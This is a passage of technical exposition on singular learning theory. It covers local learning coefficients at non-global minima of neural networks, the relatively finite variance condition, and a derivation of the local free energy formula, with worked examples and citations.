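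Linear independence also guarantees that some truths make C positive definite. It lets us choose a residual r that has zero inner product with the first three functions and any inner products we like with the other three. We can therefore make C the identity matrix and set f = g_* − r. The zero inner products make (s*, b*) a stationary point of the one-unit loss. The Hessian there is the Fisher information plus C in the block for b, so it is positive definite.

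The same parameter of the same network can therefore have a coefficient of 2 or 5/2, depending on the truth. When ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the volume shrinks by a factor of 10,000 in the realizable case and 100,000 in the other case. The Hessian of the two-unit loss at w* has rank 5 if C is positive definite, while the Fisher information there has rank 3 for either truth.

With N inputs instead of two, the same argument gives N + 1/2 when C is positive definite and (3N + 2)/4 in the realizable case, a difference of N/4. For one input, the realizable value is 5/4. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derives an upper bound for realizable truths that applies at the ends of the segment, where one of the two copies has output weight zero, and this bound is also 5/4 for one input. Ding and colleagues prove that splitting the unit into k copies still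 gives local minima if C is positive definite and every copy has a positive share. The difference between the two coefficients is then (k − 1)N/4.

Since the coefficient describes the limit as ε goes to zero, even a tiny residual can raise it from 2 to 5/2. The effect may be invisible at larger ε. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴ for a small constant c. They measure the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a chosen ε instead of in the limit. The slope is about 1/4 when ε is well above c⁴, because the fourth power dominates there, and 1/2 when ε is well below it. (They print the threshold as c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.)

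### How often training ends at such a point

Minima with split units occur in practice, but mostly in very small networks. In a simulation with one input and two logistic units, Fukumizu and Amari evaluated the error at a million random points close to a split point with t = 1/2, and every value was higher than at the split point. With one input, C is a single number, so it is positive or negative definite unless it is zero. With two inputs, they often found that C had eigenvalues of both signs, and it was definite only for some training sets and starting points.

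In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained many networks with up to five hidden units on a regression task with two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of the runs without biases ended at a minimum with duplicated units, but almost all of these minima disappeared when the networks had biases.

Larger networks in the same study often ended up in long channels that look like flat minima. In these channels, the input weights of two units approach each other, their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling very slowly. Such a channel has no local minimum at finite weights, so there is no w* at which to define the coefficient. The split unit is therefore better seen as an exactly solvable case than as a typical end point of training.

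### Measuring distance from the trained network

The truth affects the coefficient only through the cross term, and we can remove that term by measuring volume with D instead of the excess loss. For a general model,

D(w) = ∫ p(x|w*) log [p(x|w*)/p(x|w)] dx.

If the model predicts outputs from inputs, D(w) is the divergence between the output distributions predicted at w* and at w, averaged over the true distribution of inputs. The divergence-based coefficient λ_D(w*) is the exponent at which the volume of parameters with D(w) < ε, within a small ball around w*, shrinks as ε goes to zero. D is never negative and is zero at w*, so w* is a global minimum of D. The "truth" p(·|w*) is realizable by construction.

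Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version of this called the behavioral loss, which is the squared difference between the outputs at w and at w*, averaged over the training inputs. For regression, this equals D up to a factor of 2, which does not affect the exponent. For language models they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They wanted to count the ways of changing a network's parameters without changing what it computes, and saw three obstacles to using the ordinary coefficient. The first two are that parameters with equal loss may compute different functions, and that a network whose training stopped early is not at a local minimum of the loss. They introduced the behavioral loss to address both. The third is that functions that differ only by noise count as different in the limit as ε goes to zero, so they measure the slope at a chosen ε.

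Scherlis and Belrose use the divergence to define a neighbourhood of a trained network, but they estimate the neighbourhood's volume at a fixed cutoff rather than the exponent. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of about one in 10 to the power of 360 million that a random initialisation lands within 0.01 nats of the trained network. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.) They prefer the divergence to the loss partly because it constrains behaviour more tightly and partly because it works far from any local minimum.

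They also varied the cutoff and found that the volume grew roughly like ε^(d/2), as it would in a regular model with d parameters. They suggest that the choice of divergence or their Gaussian prior may explain the result. The method could also explain it, because it follows random straight lines from w* until D reaches the cutoff ε. Along any line on which D rises quadratically, the distance to the cutoff is proportional to √ε, so the volume in d dimensions is proportional to ε^(d/2). A finite sample of lines will almost surely miss directions in which D is exactly flat, so the observed growth rate is weak evidence that λ_D is d/2.

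### When the loss-based coefficient is larger

Suppose there is a constant A > 0 such that, throughout the ball,

L(w) − L(w*) ≥ A·D(w).

Then the loss-based coefficient is at least as large as the divergence-based one:

1. If the excess loss at w is below ε, then D(w) < ε/A. The region where the excess loss is below ε therefore lies inside the region where D is below ε/A.
2. The volumes satisfy V_L(ε) ≤ V_D(ε/A).
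3. Apart from constants and powers of log(1/ε), the left side shrinks like ε^λ(w*) and the right side like ε^λ_D(w*). If λ(w*) were smaller than λ_D(w*), the left side would be larger than the right for small ε. Hence λ(w*) ≥ λ_D(w*).

Watanabe introduced the inequality at global minima and calls a pair of truth and model renormalizable if it holds near them. It holds with A = 1 when the truth is realizable, since the excess loss then equals D. It also holds for regular truths. For regression, the identity for the excess loss implies that the inequality holds exactly when the cross term is at least −(1 − A)D(w). When A is below 1, the cross term can then cancel at most a fraction 1 − A of D(w). On the circle, the inequality holds with A = c, and both coefficients are 1/2.

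The split unit also satisfies the inequality. Near w*, the excess loss is comparable to a sum that includes |δ|², and D is comparable to the smaller sum obtained by replacing |δ|² with |δ|⁴. The coefficients are λ(w*) = 5/2 and λ_D(w*) = 2, so the inequality between them can be strict.

Bushnaq and colleagues claim the opposite, that the behavioral coefficient is always equal to or higher than the one from the training loss, because computing the same function as w* is a stricter requirement than having the same loss. That is true of exact equality, but the coefficient also depends on how fast each quantity grows away from its zeros. Near the split unit, the excess loss and D are both zero along the same line, but the loss grows faster than D when the two units move apart, so there is less volume at low loss than at low divergence.

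Their claim holds if the excess loss is at most a constant multiple of D, because the inclusion between the two regions is then reversed. In one model in Watanabe's paper, the cross term cancels the leading part of D, so the loss-based coefficient is the smaller of the two. Therefore, neither coefficient bounds the other in general.

### What each coefficient leaves out

The loss-based coefficient measures how much room there is to change the parameters while still predicting the true data almost as well as w* does. It treats two networks with the same average loss as equivalent, even if they make mistakes on different inputs. For instance, if the true mean is at the centre of the circle, all the models have the same loss, although D(w) is about w²/2 near w = 0.

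The divergence-based coefficient measures how much room there is to change the parameters while keeping the network's behaviour almost the same. Computing it requires inputs but no correct outputs, and it is defined even where the loss has no minimum. At the saddle points on the line of split units, with t below 0 or above 1, λ_D is still 2, while the loss-based coefficient is undefined. The drawback is that λ_D does not depend on the residual. It is 2 at w* whether the network fits the truth perfectly or badly, and it does not measure how quickly the loss rises nearby.

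The two coefficients also apply to data from different distributions. If the trained network had generated the data, the truth would be p(·|w*), which is realizable, and λ_D(w*) would multiply log n in the local free energy. Lau and colleagues create this situation in some of their experiments by using a target network to produce the labels. For data from q, λ(w*) should multiply log n instead, but this requires control over the random difference between the empirical and population losses.

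## Relatively finite variance and its local version

The empirical losses at w and w* differ by an average over the sample:

L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = (1/n) Σ f(X_i, w), where f(x, w) = log p(x|w*) − log p(x|w).

The mean E[f] of the log density ratio f under the true distribution is the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). The evidence depends on the sum of f over the n samples, which has mean nE[f] and variance n Var[f]. The parameters that matter most for the evidence have an excess loss of about 1/n, so the mean of the sum there is about 1. If its standard deviation is much larger than 1, the population loss is a poor guide to which parameters contribute most to the evidence.

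A model has relatively finite variance if there is a constant c such that, for every w in the parameter set,

E[f(X, w)²] ≤ c·E[f(X, w)].

Where the excess loss is 1/n, n times the average of f over the data therefore has mean 1 and variance at most c, for every n. If E[f²] were instead proportional to the square root of E[f], the standard deviation would grow like n^(1/4). With 10,000 data points it would be about 10, while the mean would still be 1. Watanabe gives the same intuition for why his formulas hold, which is that the mean controls the size of the fluctuation.

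The inequality bounds the mean square of f, but bounding the variance would be equivalent up to a change in the constant. The two differ by E[f]², which is at most a constant times E[f] because the excess loss is bounded on W.

Watanabe's simplest example is the normal model with mean a and variance 1, where the data come from the model with a = 0. Here f = a²/2 − ax, so E[f] = a²/2 and E[f²] = a² + a⁴/4. The ratio E[f²]/E[f] is 2 + a²/2, so c = 2.5 works for all a between −1 and 1.

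### Essential uniqueness

Relatively finite variance implies that all minimisers give the same distribution, a property called essential uniqueness. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives a short proof. If w₁ has the same loss as w*, then E[f(X, w₁)] = 0, and the condition gives E[f(X, w₁)²] ≤ 0. A square with mean zero is zero almost everywhere, so p(x|w₁) = p(x|w*) for almost every x under the true distribution. As Troiani and Murfet note, any minimiser can therefore serve as the reference.

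The inequality implies essential uniqueness, but some lists of assumptions, including those of Lau and colleagues and *From Global to Local* (2025), give the two as separate requirements. The converse is false, since Watanabe's paper on learning curves contains a model that has a single minimiser but violates the inequality.

### From the renormalizable condition to the variance bound

The earliest form is Watanabe's renormalizable condition of 2010, L(w) − L(w*) ≥ A·D(w). The variance bound follows from it in four steps:

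1. Since p(x|w*) and p(x|w) both integrate to 1, D(w) = ∫ p(x|w*) (f + e^(−f) − 1) dx.
2. The function t + e^(−t) − 1 is zero at t = 0 and close to t²/2 nearby. For |t| ≤ M it is at least b(M)t², where b(M) = (M + e^(−M) − 1)/M². For M = 1 this constant is 1/e, or about 0.37.
3. If |f| ≤ M, then D(w) ≥ b(M) ∫ p(x|w*) f² dx.
4. The renormalizable condition therefore gives L(w) − L(w*) ≥ A·b(M) ∫ p(x|w*) f² dx.

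The integral in the last line averages over data from the trained model, whereas E averages over data from the true distribution. If q(x) is at most R times p(x|w*) for every x, changing from one average to the other introduces a factor of R, and the condition holds with c = R/(A·b(M)). Watanabe stops at the fourth step, which is all his proof needs.

In regression with normal noise, f is unbounded, but we can calculate its mean square directly. Let h = g_w − g_* be the change in the network's output and r the residual at w*. For noise of variance 1, f equals h²/2 + hr minus h times the noise, so

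E[f²] = ‖h‖² + E[h²(r + h/2)²].

Since D(w) = ‖h‖²/2, this gives

2D(w) ≤ E[f²] ≤ 2(1 + M²)D(w)

whenever |r + h/2| ≤ M. For regression with bounded outputs, relatively finite variance and the renormalizable condition are therefore equivalent.

Later versions state the variance bound directly. In the paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, Watanabe requires the bound only where the excess loss is at most some small ε. If E[f²] is at most V on the whole parameter set, this restriction makes no real difference, because E[f²] ≤ (V/ε)E[f] wherever the excess loss exceeds ε.

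The current name comes from Watanabe's 2018 textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites the textbook for the condition and describes it as a technical one that makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence behave almost like a metric. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) calls it the weakest assumption currently known to support singular learning theory. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) still uses the older name, "renormalisability", for an extra assumption it adds when the truth is not realizable. Troiani and Murfet (2026) state the condition as the inequality given at the start of this section, required for every w in W.

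### Realizable and regular truths

The condition holds automatically in two standard cases. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) restates these without proof, but both proofs are short.

If the truth is realizable, then q = p(·|w*) and the mean of e^(−f) is ∫ p(x|w) dx = 1. When |f| ≤ M,

E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1] ≥ b(M)·E[f²],

so c = 1/b(M) works. For M = 1 this is e, or about 2.72. In regression, r is zero and the formula above gives c = 2 + H²/2 when |h| ≤ H, which agrees with Watanabe's normal example.

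If the truth is regular, the loss has a unique minimiser w*, and the Hessian J of the loss at w* is positive definite. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of J.

1. In a small enough ball around w*, the excess loss is at least (μ/4)|w − w*|².
2. Suppose that the gradient of log p(x|w) has length at most G(x) throughout the ball, and that E[G²] is finite. Then |f| ≤ G(x)|w − w*|, and hence E[f²] ≤ E[G²]·|w − w*|².
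3. Dividing the two bounds gives c = 4E[G²]/μ on the ball.
4. Outside the ball, the excess loss stays above some positive number, because W is closed and bounded and w* is the only minimiser. Since E[f²] is bounded, a larger constant covers the rest of W.

The realizable case doesn't apply at a non-global minimum, because no nearby parameter gives the true distribution. But the first three steps of the argument for the regular case use only the loss inside the ball, so they hold at any local minimum with a positive definite Hessian.

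The constant can still be large. Take the model whose mean (sin w, cos w) moves around a circle, and put the true mean at (0, ρ), with ρ positive. (The earlier discussion called this number c.) Then

E[f] = ρ(1 − cos w),

E[f²] = 2(1 − cos w) + ρ²(1 − cos w)²,

and the ratio is 2/ρ + ρ(1 − cos w). Near w = 0 it is about 1 for ρ = 2, about 4 for ρ = 1/2 and about 200 for ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0 the excess loss is zero everywhere while E[f²] is not, so no constant works. As the true mean approaches the centre, the coefficient stays at 1/2 but the noise becomes ever larger relative to the excess loss.

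Near a minimum w* with a positive definite Hessian J, the smallest possible c approaches twice the largest value of vᵀIv/vᵀJv over all directions v, where I is the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ at w* under the true distribution. On the circle, I = 1 and J = ρ, so the limit is 2/ρ.

### The Bernstein condition and the role of convexity

Statistical learning theory uses almost the same inequality to study how quickly prediction errors fall as the sample grows. Let X be the loss of a predictor on one data point minus the loss of the best predictor in the class. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) defines the Bernstein condition as

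E[X²] ≤ B·E[X]^κ for every predictor in the class.

Relatively finite variance is the case κ = 1 with the log loss.

The exponent κ determines how easily a poor predictor can look good by chance. With n data points, the noise in a predictor's average excess loss is at most about √(B·E[X]^κ/n). The predictor has a fair chance of having a lower loss on the sample than the best predictor only if this noise is at least comparable to its expected excess loss E[X], which limits E[X] to about (B/n)^(1/(2−κ)). With B = 1 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.01 for κ = 0 and 0.0001 for κ = 1.

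*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), by van Erven and colleagues, shows that the Bernstein condition is a special case of a more general "central condition". For the log loss, a strong form of the central condition requires a number η > 0 such that

E[e^(−ηf)] ≤ 1 for every w.

This is one-sided: it limits how far w can outperform w* on individual data points, but not how badly w can do. The Bernstein condition limits both. If |f| ≤ M, however, the two are equivalent for κ = 1, up to the constants. To go from the variance bound to the central condition, use e^(−t) ≤ 1 − t + t² for |t| ≤ 1. For η at most 1/M and 1/c, this gives

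E[e^(−ηf)] ≤ 1 − η(1 − ηc)E[f] ≤ 1.

To go back, repeat the calculation for a realizable truth with ηf in place of f.

Convexity can replace realizability in the proof because it also implies the central condition. Suppose that the model's set of distributions is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two of its distributions. The mixture (1 − t)p(x|w*) + t·p(x|w) then has a loss of at least L(w*) for every t between 0 and 1, so the derivative of its loss at t = 0 can't be negative. That derivative is 1 − E[p(X|w)/p(X|w*)], and the ratio inside the average is e^(−f). Hence E[e^(−f)] ≤ 1, with equality when the truth is realizable, and the bound E[f] ≥ b(M)·E[f²] follows as before.

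For regression, it is enough for the set of functions to be convex. If g_* + th belongs to the set for every t between 0 and 1, then its loss exceeds L(w*) by t⟨h, r⟩ + t²‖h‖²/2, which can't be negative. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives ⟨h, r⟩ ≥ 0, so the cross term never cancels any of D(w), and the renormalizable condition holds with A = 1.

The functions that a network of fixed size can compute usually do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks with k hidden units each may need up to 2k hidden units. A non-convex set can curve around the truth, so that very different functions have almost the same loss, as in the example of the circle with the true mean near its centre.

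### The local triplet

To get a local condition, Lau and colleagues treat the ball around w* as the parameter space. Their local triplet consists of the model restricted to B(w*), the truth q, and the prior divided by its mass on the ball. Restricting to the ball adds one polynomial inequality, so the parameter space still has the shape the theory requires. *From Global to Local* is equally flexible because it takes the minima over the support of the prior, which can be a ball.

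Lau and colleagues make three assumptions about the local triplet, alongside the usual analyticity and integrability conditions:

- **Minimality:** L(w) ≥ L(w*) for every w in the ball.
- **Degeneracy:** if a point P in the ball has the same loss as w*, then λ(w*) ≤ λ(P).
- **Variance:** there is a constant c such that E[f²] ≤ c·(L(w) − L(w*)) for every w in the ball.

By the argument of Nagayasu and Watanabe, the variance assumption implies that every parameter in the ball with the same population loss as w* gives the same distribution as w*. This distribution does not have to be the true distribution.

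Minimality holds on every small enough ball because w* is a local minimum. If the loss is analytic and the ball is small enough, the degeneracy assumption holds too, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of the ball's size.

If the variance assumption holds on one ball around w*, it holds with the same constant on every smaller ball around w*. Shrinking the ball can also exclude parameters farther from w* that violate the assumption. But the assumption fails on every ball if the ratio of E[f²] to the excess loss is unbounded as w approaches w*, or if there are parameters arbitrarily close to w* with the same loss but a different distribution.

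An example from Nagayasu and Watanabe shows that the variance condition can hold on a small ball around each minimum even when it fails globally. The inputs are uniform between −2 and 2, and the true mean output rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 and falls back to 0, symmetrically about x = 0. The model is a single sigmoid unit with input weight a and bias b, plus normal noise. A sigmoid can fit the rise or the fall but not both, so there are two best parameters, (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). The global condition fails because these parameters give different functions, which are mirror images of each other. But the loss is regular around each minimum, so the local condition holds at both.

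### Why the global condition is not enough

The global condition can also hold when the local one fails. Let w₀ be a global minimiser and f₀ = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w). The global condition is

E[f₀²] ≤ c₀·(K(w) − K₀).

At a non-global minimum w*, the gap Δ = K(w*) − K₀ is positive, and K(w) − K₀ is at least Δ throughout the ball. If E[f₀²] is at most V there, then c₀ = V/Δ satisfies the global inequality on the ball whatever the shape of the loss near w*, so the global condition gives no information about this minimum. The local condition instead has K(w) − K(w*) on the right-hand side, which goes to zero as w approaches w*.

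Combining two earlier examples gives a model that satisfies the global condition but not the local one. Let the model's mean be (1 + v² − v³)(sin w, cos w), and let the true mean be the origin. The truth is realizable, at v ≈ 1.4656, so the global condition holds. The points with v = 0 are non-global minima. Changing w there moves the mean around a circle without changing the loss, so the local condition fails at all of them.

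In experiments where a target network produces the labels, the truth is realizable, so relatively finite variance holds automatically, as Lau and colleagues correctly note. But that argument concerns the condition on the whole parameter space. If training stops at a non-global minimum, the local condition still needs its own justification.

### Local minima in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, and makes the same distinction between global and non-global minima. A policy with parameter w gives probability q_w(τ) to each trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states, observations and actions. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards discounted. The regret G(w), which replaces the loss, is the best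 achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return.

For a single trajectory, let g(τ) be the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it actually earned. If the model contains an optimal policy, G(w) is the mean of g(τ) under q_w. The data may come from another policy, with parameter w′, so the estimate of the regret weights each g(τ) by q_w(τ)/q_w′(τ). The contribution of one trajectory to the difference in estimated regret between w and a local minimum w₀ is therefore

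Z = (q_w(τ) − q_w₀(τ))·g(τ)/q_w′(τ).

Its mean is G(w) − G(w₀), so Z corresponds to the log density ratio f. The paper makes two assumptions:

- **Assumption 4.1:** g(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory that some policy can produce.
- **Assumption 4.2:** there is a constant C such that E[Z²] ≤ C·(G(w) − G(w₀)) for all w near w₀ and all w′.

The appendix requires the second assumption only for w′ in a closed and bounded set that contains the policies used to collect the data.

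Assumption 4.1 means that no trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. It can fail in a random environment, where a trajectory may exceed that expected return by luck. Elliott and colleagues prove that it holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy.

At a global minimum, Assumption 4.1 implies Assumption 4.2 if g and the probability ratios are bounded:

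1. The regret at w₀ is zero and is an average of numbers that are never negative. So g(τ) = 0 for every trajectory that the policy at w₀ can produce.
2. The term with q_w₀ therefore vanishes, leaving Z = q_w(τ)g(τ)/q_w′(τ), which is never negative.
3. If q_w ≤ M·q_w′ and g ≤ g_max, then Z is at most M·g_max. Hence E[Z²] ≤ M·g_max·E[Z], and C = M·g_max works.

This argument fails at a non-global minimum because the regret there is positive, so the policy at w₀ produces some trajectories with g(τ) > 0. The term with q_w₀ no longer vanishes, and Z can be positive on some trajectories and negative on others. These values can cancel, making the mean of Z small while its mean square stays large.

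Elliott and colleagues state that Assumption 4.2 must be verified separately at a degenerate minimum that is not global. They predict that the posterior will move from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones as data accumulate. They make this prediction by comparing the free energies of different local minima, so it depends on the assumption.

Their shortcut at global minima has no direct counterpart for the log loss, because f is positive for some data points and negative for others even when the truth is realizable. The proof for realizable truths instead uses the fact that both densities integrate to 1.

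### Checking the condition at a given minimum

A positive definite Hessian at w* is the simplest sufficient test, but it rarely applies to neural networks. A more useful test allows flat directions if moving along them leaves the distribution unchanged.

Suppose the minimisers near w* form a smooth curve or surface S and all give the same distribution. Suppose also that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to S, so that the rank of the Hessian is d minus the dimension of S. The proof for regular truths then needs only a small change. Let v be the displacement of w from S. The excess loss is at least a positive multiple of |v|². Since f is zero on S, |f| is at most G(x)|v|, where G(x) again bounds the gradient. Hence E[f²] is at most E[G²]·|v|², and the ratio of E[f²] to the excess loss is bounded. The local learning coefficient is half the rank of the Hessian.

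The example with one hidden unit split into two passes this test when its inner Hessian C is positive definite, because the minimisers near w* then form a line of parameters that all give the same function, and the Hessian has rank 5 in six dimensions. The variance condition therefore holds at this minimum, even though it is degenerate and not global.

When the Hessian has too many zero eigenvalues, convexity may still help. In regression it is enough that the functions computed by parameters in the ball form a convex set. Consider again the model with mean 1 + w² − w³, data from N(0, 1) and the non-global minimum at w = 0. For w between −1/2 and 1/2, the means fill the interval from 1 to 1.375, which is convex. With h = w² − w³,

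E[f] = h(1 + h/2) and E[f²] = h² + h²(1 + h/2)².

The ratio is at most about 0.76 on this interval and goes to zero as w approaches 0. The Hessian at w = 0 is positive definite here anyway. If we replace w² − w³ with w⁴, the Hessian there vanishes, but the means still fill an interval starting at 1, so the variance condition holds.

A quick check can also rule the condition out. Let v be a direction with vᵀJv = 0. At w* + tv, the excess loss is at most of order t³, whereas E[f²] is approximately t²·vᵀIv. Unless vᵀIv is also zero, the ratio of E[f²] to the excess loss grows without bound as t goes to zero. The condition therefore requires that moving along any such v leave the log density unchanged to first order, for almost every data point. In regression, this means that every zero direction of the Hessian must also be a zero direction of the Fisher information. Passing the check is not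 sufficient, because it ignores higher-order terms.

All these tests depend on the true distribution, which is unknown for real data. We could try to estimate the ratio of E[f²] to E[f] from N fresh examples, but this becomes difficult close to w*. If E[f²] is about c times the excess loss ε, the average of f has a standard error of about √(cε/N), which is smaller than ε only if N exceeds c/ε. With c = 4 and ε equal to one millionth, that means more than 4 million examples, and the required number grows without bound as ε goes to zero, which is the limit the condition concerns.

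Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for their experiments on real data. They add that the technical assumptions of singular learning theory are sufficient but not necessary for many of its results, and that most can be relaxed case by case.

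## How the local condition yields the free energy formula

Let B be a small closed ball around a local minimum w*, and suppose that the variance condition holds on B. The local free energy F_n(B), which is minus the logarithm of the evidence integrated over B, then satisfies

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

The proof applies Watanabe's argument for the whole parameter space to the ball. It has six steps, and only the fourth uses the variance condition directly.

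The excess loss is H(w) = L(w) − L(w*), and its empirical counterpart is H_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w*). H_n(w) is the sample average of the log density ratio f(X_i, w), and H(w) is the expected value of f(X_i, w).

### Reducing the integral to the low-loss region

The first step factors out the empirical loss at w*. Since L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + H_n(w),

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) − log Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ exp(−nH_n(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over B.

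This is an identity and needs no assumptions. It also explains why the formula contains the empirical loss at w* rather than the population loss: nL_n(w*) and nL(w*) differ by a random amount of order √n. If log p(X|w*) has standard deviation 1 and n is 10,000, the typical difference is 100, while the term λ log n is only 4.6 for λ = 1/2.

The second step discards the parameters in B whose excess loss is at least some small ε. Let η_n(w) = √n(H(w) − H_n(w)) be the scaled noise, and let M_n be the largest value of |η_n| on the ball. Where H(w) ≥ ε,

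nH_n(w) = nH(w) − √n η_n(w) ≥ nε − √n M_n.

These parameters therefore contribute at most exp(−nε + √n M_n) to Z_n, which is negligible compared with any power of n if M_n is bounded in probability. Watanabe gets that bound by assuming f is analytic in w and has finite moments of order six or higher.

The threshold can shrink with n, like n^(−r) for any r below 1/2, but this argument does not cover the parameters that matter most. Where the excess loss is 1/n, the signal nH(w) is 1, while the bound on the noise is √n M_n, which is about 100 if n is 10,000 and M_n is about 1. We therefore need a tighter bound on the noise near the minimisers.

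### Dividing the log density ratio

One idea is to measure the noise in units of √H. With A_n(w) = η_n(w)/√H(w), we have

nH_n(w) = nH(w) − √(nH(w)) A_n(w).

Watanabe explains in the 2022 review that A_n becomes 0/0 at the minimisers. This happens even for a normal distribution in the plane with mean w and variance 1 in each direction, when the data have mean zero. In this case H(w) = |w|²/2. If S_n is the sum of the data points divided by √n, then A_n(w) = √2 (w/|w|)·S_n. This value depends on the direction of w, so A_n has no limit as w goes to zero.

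The third step, resolution of singularities, gives each direction its own coordinates. On each chart,

H(π(u)) = u^(2k) and φ(π(u))|π′(u)| = b(u)|u^h|,

where u^k is short for u₁^k₁ ⋯ u_d^k_d, and b is positive. This step requires H to be analytic and never negative on B. In the example of the plane, one chart sets w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂, so u₂ records the direction. There f/u₁ = u₁(1 + u₂²)/2 − (x₁ + u₂x₂), which is well defined even at u₁ = 0. The same holds in general: *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) points out that the noise process is ill-defined at the minimisers in the original parameters but well defined after resolution.

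The fourth step uses the variance condition, which now reads

E[f(X, π(u))²] ≤ c·u^(2k).

The root mean square of f is therefore at most √c·|u^k|. Fix all the coordinates except u₁ and expand f in powers of u₁. If the expansion contained a power lower than k₁, then f would shrink too slowly as u₁ goes to zero and would violate the bound. Every term must therefore contain the factor u₁^k₁. Repeating the argument for the other coordinates gives

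f(x, π(u)) = u^k a(x, u),

where a is analytic in u. Watanabe remarks in the paper on learning curves that this factorisation needs both the resolution and the variance condition. Taking means on both sides gives E[a(X, u)] = u^k, and the variance bound gives E[a(X, u)²] ≤ c.

The noise can grow no faster than the square root of the signal. Take c = 1. At an excess loss of 100/n, the signal summed over the sample is 100 and the noise is about 10, so the parameter gets almost no weight, whether the noise raises or lowers it. At 1/n, both are about 1. At 0.01/n, the noise is about 0.1 and the signal is 0.01, so the noise is larger, but both are too small to change the weight much. The noise can therefore change the weight of the important parameters only by a factor that doesn't grow with n. This affects the constant in the free energy but not the coefficient of log n.

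### The noise as a random function

The fifth step collects the noise into a single random function on the chart,

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(X_i, u)],

so that

nH_n(π(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u).

Negating this expression gives the exponent in Z_n, −n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξ_n(u). At any fixed u, ξ_n(u) is a scaled sum of independent terms with mean zero and variance at most c, so the central limit theorem applies, but the proof needs a result that holds for all u at once. Under Watanabe's assumptions, ξ_n converges in distribution to a Gaussian process ξ, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The covariance of ξ(u) and ξ(v) is E[a(X, u)a(X, v)] − u^k v^k.

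At the minimisers, the variance of ξ is E[a²], which equals 2 if the truth is realizable. At a non-global minimum, the variance can take other values. In the model whose mean moves around a circle, it becomes very large when the true mean is close to the centre. The formula still holds, but its remainder can be large.

Functions can converge at each point and still oscillate increasingly wildly as n grows. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* rules this out by bounding the sixth moments of the largest values of ξ_n and of its gradient, with bounds that do not depend on n. Elliott and colleagues report that a version of the argument in Watanabe's 2009 book needs an extra step, because bounding the size of the functions does not confine them to a compact set. They supply this step by also controlling the gradient.

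*Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) describes the convergence argument in Watanabe's 2018 textbook as heuristic and notes that the argument requires f/u^k to have at least d/2 + 1 derivatives. Analytic functions have derivatives of every order, but the log density ratio of a ReLU network may not. Showing that such a network has a volume exponent therefore does not establish the free energy formula.

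To obtain an O_p(1) remainder, it is enough that the largest value of |ξ_n|, which we call R_n, stays bounded in probability. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

|√n u^k ξ_n(u)| ≤ ½n u^(2k) + ½R_n².

Let Z(s) = ∫ exp(−sH(w)) φ(w) dw over the ball, which involves no randomness. Apart from the negligible high-loss region,

exp(−R_n²/2)·Z(3n/2) ≤ Z_n ≤ exp(R_n²/2)·Z(n/2).

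Nagayasu and Watanabe use this inequality to control the random part of the free energy, and Elliott and colleagues use it to compare the random and non-random evidence. Replacing n by n/2 or 3n/2 changes λ log n only by a constant. The Gaussian limit also implies that the remainder converges in distribution.

### Reading off the powers of n

The sixth step substitutes t = n u^(2k), which groups the parameters by n times their excess loss. Let v(s) be the derivative of the volume V(s), so that v(s) ds is the prior mass with excess loss between s and s + ds. For small s,

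v(s) ≈ C s^(λ−1) (log 1/s)^(m−1)

for some constant C. Setting s = t/n turns log(1/s) into log n − log t, which is close to log n for the values of t that matter. Hence

v(t/n) dt/n ≈ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) t^(λ−1) dt.

Multiplying by exp(−t) and integrating over t gives

Z(n) ≈ C Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

where Γ(λ) = ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t) dt is the gamma function. Minus the logarithm of Z(n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, which proves the formula. This step requires a prior that is positive at w* and a ball small enough for its exponent and multiplicity to be λ(w*) and m(w*).

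Keeping the noise in the integral gives Watanabe's more precise result:

Z_n ≈ n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) ∫ du* ∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n(u)) dt.

The outer integral runs over the most degenerate minimisers, where every coordinate that attains the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) is zero. For charts that contain both signs of u^k, the term √t ξ_n(u) takes the sign of u^k. The double integral converges in distribution to a positive random variable, and its negative logarithm is the O_p(1) term.

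If we use L instead of L_n throughout, there is no noise to control, so the formula holds at every local minimum without the variance condition. Elliott and colleagues point this out for their loss.

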